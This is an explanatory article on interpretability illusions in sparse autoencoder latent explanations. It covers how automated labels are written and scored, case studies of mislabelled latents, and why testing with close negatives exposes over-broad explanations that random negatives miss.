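# Interpretability illusions in sparse autoencoder explanations, and how to test them with close negatives

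## What a latent is and how its explanation is written and scored

An interpretability illusion is an explanation of some part of a neural network that fits the examples people looked at but misdescribes what that part responds to. These illusions occur in work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a language model's internal activity into many separate units called latents. Each latent usually has a one-sentence explanation of what activates it. There can be millions of latents, too many for people to label, so language models write and grade the explanations. One way to catch a bad explanation is to test it on close negatives, which are texts that closely resemble the ones that activate the latent but don't activate it themselves.

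### From neurons to latents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each entry in this list is called a neuron. Most neurons do not stand for just one thing, which makes the network much harder to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

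One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, its own weighted combination of many neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so only a few directions are active at once and the network can usually distinguish them.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token that follows A but can only narrow the others to three possibilities, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow the next token to two possibilities. Training favours this second neuron because the loss is lower,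 at ln 2, about 0.69.

An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. In its basic form it has two steps:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$ with one number per latent, and the ReLU function sets every negative number to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$. Each latent has its own direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), and the decoder adds these directions up, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training minimises

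$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations, which encourages the SAE to reconstruct $x$ from few latents at a time; $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The objective does not reward a latent for matching a concept that a person could name. Many latents do seem to match one, but this is an empirical finding that has to be checked for each latent.

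*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "and he was over the moon to find" in its instructions to the explainer, with activations of 5 on "over", 6 on "the" and 9 on "moon", and none marked on the other words. To see how such numbers are computed, suppose the latent's encoder bias is −2. If its row of encoder weights multiplied by $x$ gives 11 at "moon", the activation is 11 − 2 = 9, and the decoder adds nine times the latent's direction to its reconstruction. If the product at "find" is 1, the sum is −1, and the ReLU sets the activation to zero.

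*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

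Newer SAEs mostly keep this design and change how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations at each token and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every activation below a positive threshold, which it learns separately for each latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, chose JumpReLU for their SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models and replaced the sum of activations in the penalty with a count of active latents. For anyone testing explanations the threshold has a practical consequence, because it decides what counts as silence: with a threshold of 5.5, the latent in the example would no longer fire on "over". (Many papers call the unit a "feature". McDougall and colleagues say "latent" so as to keep the learned unit apart from the concept it is supposed to represent.)

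### Writing the explanation

The automated method was first used on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain neurons of the older model GPT-2 and score the explanations. OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, gives the total as 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. Bricken and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE latents, with Claude as the language model, and found that Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a cheaper open-source version, which Paulo and colleagues then ran on millions of latents.

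Paulo and colleagues first ran the language model and its SAE over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30% of the latents per layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. The pipeline then picks examples from this record to show the explainer, the language model that writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that picking only the texts with the strongest activations, the simplest method, gives concise and specific explanations that do worse on texts that activate the latent weakly. They therefore sample from the whole range of activations and show the explainer 40 texts of 32 tokens each.

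A language model then reads texts with delimiters around the active tokens and the tokens' strengths listed after each text, and writes a short description of what the examples share. The prompt includes a sample answer for "over the moon" and two similar idioms: "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This step cost about $200 per million latents at 2025 prices.

In this set-up the explainer receives only texts on which the latent fires, so it has no direct evidence about where the latent stops firing. Bricken and colleagues had been more careful. They gave Claude 49 examples, of which five were random texts and ten showed the latent's strongest tokens in other contexts. If a latent fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, those ten would contain "the" in writing about other things.

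An explanation in this sense describes only the inputs that activate a latent. Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues mention one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A low score for such a latent may be weak evidence that its behaviour is disorderly.

### Three ways to score it

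The scorer is a language model that receives the explanation and a set of fresh texts, without the true activations, and predicts where the latent fires. It can be the same model as the explainer if it starts a new conversation and only the explanation carries over. The task commonly takes one of three forms.

**Simulation** asks for the most. The scorer predicts a number for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the true ones $a_t$, over all tokens of all the texts together:

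$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

If each of the eight words in the idiom example is one token, and the true activations are 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 9, 0, 0, then a scorer that predicts 8 on each word of "over the moon" and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.95. Predicting 1 instead of 8 would give the same result, because multiplying all predictions by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). The simulation score therefore depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their overall scale. It also tends to be higher for broad explanations.

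In **detection**, the scorer predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a text, rather than on which tokens. EleutherAI drew five activating texts from each tenth of the activation range, 50 in all, and added 20 random texts on which the latent does not fire. It showed the scorer five texts at a time, in mixed order. The scorer can do well without identifying which word activates the latent.

**Fuzzing** returns to judging individual tokens, but with less compute. The scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Implementations differ in how they make the wrong items. EleutherAI marked the wrong tokens in texts on which the latent does fire, whereas the runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents and their explanations, use marked texts on which the latent does not fire. EleutherAI acknowledged a weakness in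 its version, having found on inspection that the scorer failed to recognise the wrongly marked texts.

The methods can give the same explanation very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the explanation, but could not use the explanation to tell which of the many texts containing "is" would activate the latent. Another latent, explained as firing on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required the scorer to pick out the exact part of the address. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

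People have chosen scoring methods largely by cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents, with 100 texts per latent and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as scorer, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

### Names for the errors

Detection treats the explanation as a classifier. It sorts texts into those on which the latent should fire and those on which it should not, and the SAE supplies the true answers. Suppose a scorer works through EleutherAI's mix of 50 activating and 20 silent texts, with these (invented) results:

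| | Latent fires | Latent stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Explanation predicts firing** | 45 hits | 8 false alarms |
| **Explanation predicts silence** | 5 misses | 12 correct rejections |

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real (45 of 53, or 0.85). Recall is the share of real activations that the explanation predicts (45 of 50, or 0.90). EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it is too broad and also covers other uses of "stop". "Stop after don't" is too narrow. Its precision is high, but it misses "stop" after "won't", so its recall is low.

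Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers on each kind of text:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} + \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{correct rejections} + \text{false alarms}}\right)$$

The balanced accuracy in the table is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. Plain accuracy would be 57 of 70, or 0.81. Because most of the texts are activating, a scorer that answered yes to everything would still have a plain accuracy of 0.71, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

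Some papers use these terms the other way round, because they treat the latent as a detector of a concept and count the latent's errors rather than the explanation's. If the latent fires on a text outside the concept, they call it a "false positive"; here it is a miss, since the explanation predicted silence. If the latent stays silent on a text inside the concept, they call it a "false negative", which is a false alarm here. Templeton and colleagues follow this usage, so their "specificity" (when the latent is active, the concept is present) corresponds to recall in the table above, and their "sensitivity" (when the text matches the explanation, the latent fires) corresponds to precision. Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), read an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept,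 so a false alarm contradicts the "all" and a miss contradicts the "only".

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes its interpretability score as the average precision of the judge's predictions, but the accompanying formula computes accuracy.

### What is in use now

Delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released, is still current, and Neuronpedia runs an offshoot of its predecessor. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares whole SAEs on eight metrics. Its interpretability metric is a form of detection in which a language model writes the description, then uses it to pick out activating texts from a mix that also contains random ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows that protocol with GPT-4o-mini. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits the public tools that practitioners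 rely on, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, with Llama Scope as a check on a second model family.

The stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia deserve some caution because a rule that ignores the explanation can score well on them. Chen found that each activating text is a 17-token window cut around the strongest activation, so that activation is nearly always on the ninth token. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 latents of GPT-2 small, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880 if the marks on texts that don't activate the latent are placed at random. There is little sign that the scorers used the shortcut, though only 16 items per scorer could have revealed it. Chen recommends reporting every score next to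 the best score a rule can get on the same items without the explanation, and checking that the scorer falls to that level or below when given a shuffled explanation.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding protocol. Two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write explanations and score the other's. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating text above a randomly chosen silent one, on which the latent does not fire. The test set for each latent contains up to 50 activating texts, 50 random silent texts, and up to 50 more silent texts on which a different latent with a similar decoder direction fires. SAEBench's interpretability test includes random controls but no texts of this last kind.

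## How an explanation can look right and be wrong

The phrase "interpretability illusion" comes from a study of neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded one list of 768 activations per sentence from its final layer. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

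The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a clear pattern in each of three text collections, but the pattern was different each time. In sentences from the question site Quora, people asked what a particular song meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences opened with a date and reported an event. In a set of novels, they described people pulling things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Researchers who each had only one of these collections would have written confident but different labels for the same neuron.

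To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that came from neurons and in only 4 of 29 sets drawn at random, but they also found one in 27 of 33 sets that came from random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons). The samples are small, but they suggest that a pattern in the top ten sentences is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role, since an arbitrary direction produces one about as often. On average, a pattern covered about seven of the ten sentences, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

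Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for the illusion. The first is that the datasets differ so much that a simple classifier could usually tell which one a sentence came from, so the top sentences in each come from different regions of BERT's activation space. The second is that sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, so a neuron's top ten sentences can share a topic that the neuron does not track. The third is annotator error. They advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets.

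(In 2023 Makelov and colleagues gave the phrase a separate technical meaning, for experiments that swap part of a model's activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions in that sense.)

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied the term "interpretability illusion" to SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and found many latents whose meaning seemed obvious from a random selection of activating texts. They warned that this impression can be an illusion, because an overly broad explanation also fits all of those texts. This differs somewhat from the problem in BERT, where neuron 221 got a new interpretation with each dataset. An SAE latent's label can fit all its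 activating texts and still be wrong because it also covers many texts that don't activate the latent. Gao and colleagues add that this failure gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

### Errors in two directions

Close negatives never activate the latent, so they can reveal an explanation's false positives but not its false negatives. Finding a false negative requires a text that activates the latent but that the explanation does not cover.

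Templeton and colleagues tested a latent that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. "Typos" would have been a natural label but too broad, because the latent did not fire on typos in ordinary English prose. "Typos in code" would have been too narrow, because the latent also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They chose the label "errors in code", and noted that they had not shown that the latent fires on every kind of error.

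### Too broad

Gao and colleagues cite an example from Bills and colleagues' work on neurons that resembles EleutherAI's "stop" example. The unit fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still gets a high score. Close negatives are the right tool for finding such errors. For example, the sentence "the bus will stop here" should produce a false alarm.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a more extreme case among public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 model. One latent is labelled "words related to coffee", but it fired on only two of the coffee terms they tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica". The other terms are close negatives that the label wrongly covers. Broad labels also make neighbouring latents hard to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues compared five coffee latents from a single layer, using ten phrases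 written to suit each label. On the phrases for "references to coffee and its cultural significance", such as "espresso diplomacy", the latent with that label came fourth of the five. Some of the phrases are odd, so this is only modest evidence against the label.

Sometimes an explanation omits a condition that a reader would not think to check. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents from Google's Gemma 2 model could serve as classifiers. Latent 122774, explained as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, this fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The label is accurate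 for English text but gives a false alarm on a French sentence about a living room, because it implies that the latent will fire. Readers can't assume that every latent is tied to one language, either, because Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on descriptions of the bridge in several languages.

A close negative can show that an explanation and its latent disagree, but not which one is at fault. The latent may detect the concept imperfectly, or a more specific latent may activate in its place on some texts, which researchers call absorption.

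### Too narrow

Another of Ronge and colleagues' latents has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fired on a passage about exposure to loud noise and new ideas, which fits the label, but also on a sentence about a photographer setting the exposure for a sunset, which the label misses. No set of close negatives could have included the photography sentence, because the latent fires on it. A tester would find such sentences by sampling widely from the texts that activate the latent, without using the label to choose them.

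A narrow explanation can have high precision. Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to measure the precision of English explanations with GPT-4, so they used a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph, whose explanations are short token patterns. For each activating text, the method finds the shortest stretch ending at the active token that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then checks which tokens in that stretch can be replaced by a blank. One latent's explanation had a recall of only 0.56, but its precision was 0.97, so testing it with close negatives would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

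### A spelling taken for a concept

A latent in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but when Ronge and colleagues tested it on a short passage about coffee shops and coffins, it fired on the letters "coff" in both. The latent also affects what the model writes about coffins. When they suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin".

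The coffin sentences are misses because the latent fires on them even though they have nothing to do with coffee. A tester might write sentences like these as close negatives, but they don't qualify because the latent fires. If the latent responds only to the spelling, there should also be false alarms, such as a paragraph about espresso that never uses the word "coffee". Ronge and colleagues write in one place that the latent fires on coffee and related terms as well as on "coff", but in another that it fires on the letters instead. Testing the latent on a few paragraphs like the espresso one would settle which description is right.

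A latent explained as "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Amplifying the latent could have made this wrong explanation look right. When Ronge and colleagues did so and asked for a country in North Africa, the model changed its answer from Algeria to Morocco. But when they amplified it with the prompt "My day starts", the model wrote "morning" over and over and didn't mention Morocco.

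Surrounding phrases can mislead an explainer as easily as spelling can. One latent was labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it fires mainly on the words that follow "cup of" or "drank". It fired on "cup of poison", which the label misses unless poison counts as a drink. It did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself, so the label gives a false alarm there. Close negatives would reveal the false alarm but not the miss.

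All these cases come from a few short passages, and Ronge and colleagues present them as examples, not as a representative sample. They show that some labels people can look up today contain such errors, but not how common the errors are.

### Meanings below the top examples

A latent can also fire strongly on one kind of text and weakly on another. Templeton and colleagues' "transit infrastructure" latent fires most strongly on text about trains, tunnels and bridges, but it also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A label that describes only transport would miss these instructions.

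This may not be a second meaning. A through-hole is a passage from one side to the other, like a tunnel, so the latent may respond to one abstract idea that the label describes too narrowly. Templeton and colleagues lean towards this view, and cite the case as a sign that weak activations often keep some connection to the main concept. Gao and colleagues were less optimistic about their own latents, and wrote that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially for GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

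Close negatives don't help in either case. The explanation "trains, tunnels and bridges" could pass a very demanding set of them, because the latent fires on every text the explanation gets wrong. The tester has to sample weak activations separately.

### Plainly wrong labels

Some labels seem to describe the wrong thing altogether. Kantamneni and colleagues found the single latent that best solved each of their classification tasks, then had GPT-4o explain it. The best latent for recognising Italy had an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best one for the United Kingdom had an AUROC of 0.978 and the label "information related to professional roles, locations, and organizations". If the Italy latent activated on text about an Italian town that mentioned no researchers, that would be a miss for its label. A list of Norwegian authors would be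 a good close negative to try, because it fits the label but has no connection to Italy. If the latent did not activate on the list, that would be a false alarm for the label.

But a high AUROC does not prove that the latent represents Italy. Kantamneni and colleagues found another latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently because it fired on punctuation and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. GPT-4o had explained this latent as "statistical or numerical data and measurements". They conclude that the Italy latent fires on Italian concepts, which is plausible given its AUROC of 0.989, but it could be narrower. If it fires mostly on Italian surnames in lists of authors, GPT-4o's explanation was right about the authors but missed that their surnames were Italian.

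Ronge and colleagues report an even clearer failure, in which a latent explained as "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" fires on 96.67% of all tokens, nearly all of them unrelated to climate change. Close negatives would be almost impossible to find, because the latent fires somewhere in almost every text of normal length. They would also be unnecessary, because a few randomly chosen activating texts would be enough to reject the label.

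### Why reading the top examples favours these errors

Templeton and colleagues print examples for each latent from its top 20 inputs, and provide a larger random sample on a separate page. Reading only the top inputs favours broad explanations. If all 20 contain "don't stop", they also all contain "stop", so nothing in them counts against the simpler description. An explainer biased towards short, familiar concepts will tend to choose it.

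Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Paulo and colleagues do, does not solve this problem, because the explainer still gets no texts where the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues warned about randomly chosen activations, not the strongest ones.

A wider sample does help with misses. Suppose 5% of a latent's activating texts belong to a second meaning, and all of them activate it weakly. The 20 texts that activate it most strongly will include none of these. A random sample of 40 activating texts will include at least one about 87% of the time, since 0.95⁴⁰ is roughly 0.13. If the second meaning makes up only 1% of the texts, the chance falls to about 33%. Even when the sample includes such a text, the explainer has to notice that it doesn't fit. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators accepted patterns that left about three sentences in ten unexplained.

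The choice of corpus can also make a wrong explanation look right. If a latent fires on both coffee and coffins, but its strongest activations in the corpus are all on coffee, then "coffee" will look like a good explanation.

### What SAE developers say

The people who build SAEs have acknowledged much of this. According to Ronge and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in 2024 that automated labels should count only as hypotheses about what a latent represents. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they did not believe their latents were completely monosemantic, and that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

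Templeton and colleagues confirmed that activating texts match the explanation less well as activation weakens, and offered several possible reasons. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may also separate concepts imperfectly, or the explanation may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at weak activations. Templeton and colleagues were not too worried, because they expect very weak activations to mean little and the strongest ones to affect the model's behaviour most. Setting activations below a threshold to zero can also remove many of the poor matches with little harm to the reconstruction.

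This is a reasonable defence against some misses, particularly when a user cares only about strong activations. It does not cover the latent that fired strongly on camera exposure. It also does not cover over-broad explanations, because in a false alarm the latent does not activate at all. Templeton and colleagues said they had more difficulty with this problem and could not find a scalable, rigorous way to measure how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its explanation, partly because it is hard to generate such text without bias. They added that many latents may represent something more specific than their visualisations show, and would then fail to fire on some of the text that matches the label.

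## Why random negatives miss the errors

Detection requires some texts that don't activate the latent, and the easiest way to get them is to sample at random from all such texts. Most of these random negatives are unrelated to the explanation. An explanation that is too broad produces false positives only on the texts it wrongly covers, and those can be so rare in a large corpus that a random sample contains none.

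### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for the "stop" latent described earlier. A corpus contains 1,000,000 windows, which are short, equal-length stretches of text. The word "stop" appears in 10,000 of them. The latent fires only on the 1,000 windows where "stop" follows "don't" or "can't". The explanation being tested is "the word stop", and the scorer applies it without mistakes.

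Over the whole corpus, this explanation has perfect recall but only 10% precision, because the feature fires on only 1,000 of the 10,000 windows where the explanation predicts it will.

A tester who doesn't know this takes 50 activating windows and 50 random negatives. The scorer gets all the activating windows right. Of the 999,000 silent windows, 9,000 contain "stop", so each random negative has about a 0.9% chance of causing a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms is 50 × 0.009, or 0.45, and the chance of none is 0.991⁵⁰, or about 64%. The expected balanced accuracy is about 99.5%.

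If the tester had instead used 50 close negatives, all silent windows that contain "stop", the scorer would have produced a false positive on every one. Balanced accuracy would have fallen to 50%, the same as guessing.

The link between the test and the corpus is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the activation rate (the share of all windows on which the latent fires), $s$ is the recall, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate (the share of silent windows on which the explanation predicts firing). Here that gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009), or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of $s$ and $1-f$, and in that average a false-alarm rate of 0.9% looks negligible. But it applies to 999,000 windows, so it produces nine false alarms for every hit. The formula needs the rate over all silent windows. Putting in the 100% rate from the close negatives would give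 a precision of 0.1%, which is much too low, so anyone who wants the corpus precision has to weight the two kinds of negative.

Drawing more random negatives doesn't help much. A tester needs about 330 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one false alarm, and could easily blame that one on the scorer. If a real scorer wrongly answers yes on 1% of random texts, a correct explanation will look about as bad as "the word stop" does with a perfect scorer.

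Random negatives can also make a tester choose the worse of two explanations, because almost any explanation rejects nearly all of them, which leaves recall to decide the ranking. Suppose "stop" follows "don't" in 600 of the activating windows and "can't" in the other 400. The narrower explanation, "stop after don't", has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. On the test with random negatives, its expected balanced accuracy is 80%, compared with 99.5% for "the word stop". But on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed over the whole corpus, the narrower explanation scores 0.75 and the broader one 0.18.

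### Rarer latents

The problem is worse for rarer latents. Rearranging the formula shows that an explanation with perfect recall and 10% precision has a false-alarm rate of roughly nine times the activation rate. If the latent fires a tenth as often, a random negative is about a tenth as likely to reveal the explanation's error. The table holds recall at 100% and precision at 10%, and varies only how often the latent fires.

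| Latent fires on | Expected balanced accuracy | Chance of no false alarm in 50 random negatives | Random negatives for a 95% chance of one false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 window in 100 | 95.5% | 0.9% | 32 |
| 1 window in 1,000 | 99.5% | 64% | about 330 |
| 1 window in 10,000 | 99.95% | 96% | about 3,300 |

Precision also depends on how often the latent fires. If the false-alarm rate stays at 0.9% but the latent fires in one window in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the test score doesn't change, but precision falls from 10% to about 1%.

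Many real latents are this rare. About 30% of those in Paulo and colleagues' SAE fire on at most about one in 1,560 texts of 32 tokens. This arithmetic is the reason for the earlier warning from Gao and colleagues about larger SAEs.

### Scores that favour broad explanations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for this weakness. They took the best-fitting concept for each of a set of units from vision and language models, then labelled random extra inputs with that concept until it covered twice as many. The enlarged concept is too broad, so a usable score should fall, and they counted a drop of just 0.001 as enough. Recall never fell, balanced accuracy fell for 54% of the units, AUROC for 59%, and F1 for 99.8%. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

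The units were mostly neurons and linear classifiers, but the same cause applies to SAE latents. In simulations with ideal neurons, every score except recall detected the extra labels when the neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs. For neurons that fired less often, the drop in the failing scores shrank towards zero. If a unit fires on one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labelled with the concept lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.0005.

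Switching to F1 doesn't fix a test that uses equal numbers of activating texts and random negatives. In the "stop" example, the sample contains 50 hits and an average of 0.45 false alarms, so precision within the sample is about 99%. Oikarinen and colleagues instead computed F1 on data where each unit fired at its natural rate.

The same distinction explains why simulation favours broad explanations. EleutherAI pointed out that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. Suppose each window has 32 tokens and at most one "stop", and the latent always fires with the same strength. On the sample of 100 windows, the simulator's correlation is 1 if the sample contains no false alarms and 0.99 if it contains one. Over every token in the corpus, the correlation is only 0.32, roughly the square root of the precision.

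So correlation can detect an over-broad explanation, depending on how the inputs are sampled. The simulation scores of Bills and colleagues come from a sample that is half strong activations and half random text. When Oikarinen and colleagues copied that design, with 25 inputs of each kind, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% on uniform samples. They think this sampling design also explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that had scored very well on simulation.

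Uniform sampling is inefficient, though, because a thousand windows would contain about one activation of the "stop" latent. Testers therefore add activating texts.

There is some evidence that real explanations have hidden precision problems. EleutherAI gave a language model 300 explanations of latents from a GPT-2 SAE and asked it to use each one to write ten texts that should activate the latent. For a "significant fraction" of the explanations, the texts did not activate the latent. Some explanations may have left out a necessary context, but the model may also have written poor examples, and EleutherAI did not separate the two causes.

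### High scores from random transformers

If a high score were good evidence that a latent captures something the language model has learned, latents from an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the normal models and on three random versions of each:

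- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word appeared again.

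They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and scored the explanations. The main score was AUROC on fuzzing, with detection as a second measure. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Detection results were similar.

The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that these scores worked well for telling trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

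The explanations in these results could still be correct. A random network applies the same fixed operations to every token, so a given word still produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, which an SAE can detect. One latent from an untrained model fires on "papers" in all three of its printed examples, and its explanation begins by naming that word. That explanation may well be true, in which case a high score is the right result, but the score would not show that the model had learned a concept. The control fits this account, since removing each word's consistent vector also removed the high scores.

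Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each latent fired on, using the entropy of its activations across tokens. This entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models, meaning that latents fired on one or a few tokens. Some latents in the trained model fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that scored well. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't reveal whether SAEs learn more from trained transformers than from random ones, not that they learn nothing more.

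Other explanations from the random models do look too broad. One latent fires on "small" in its printed examples, but its explanation covers adjectives describing size. One of those examples also contains "large dogs", but "large" is not an active token. Detection would count this example as a success because the latent fires somewhere in the text. A text with "large" but not "small" would be a good close negative to try.

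### High scores from partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with further checks on a later layer and on Llama 3 8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines. The first fixed the decoder directions at random values. The second, called Soft-Frozen, let the decoder directions move during training but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

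The interpretability test had the same design as the "stop" example, with 50 activating texts and 50 random negatives per latent. GPT-4o-mini wrote each explanation from up to 15 of the strongest examples, and a separate instance classified the 100 texts. Over 200 latents, mean accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for Soft-Frozen (0.87 in the abstract). These figures come from a single run, so the small gap is weak evidence either way. An explanation as imprecise as "the word stop" could score above both averages, with an expected accuracy of 0.995.

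The baseline that came so close was only partly random. Its encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was trained. Its decoder directions could also move some way from their random starts. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that start. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. They present the work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

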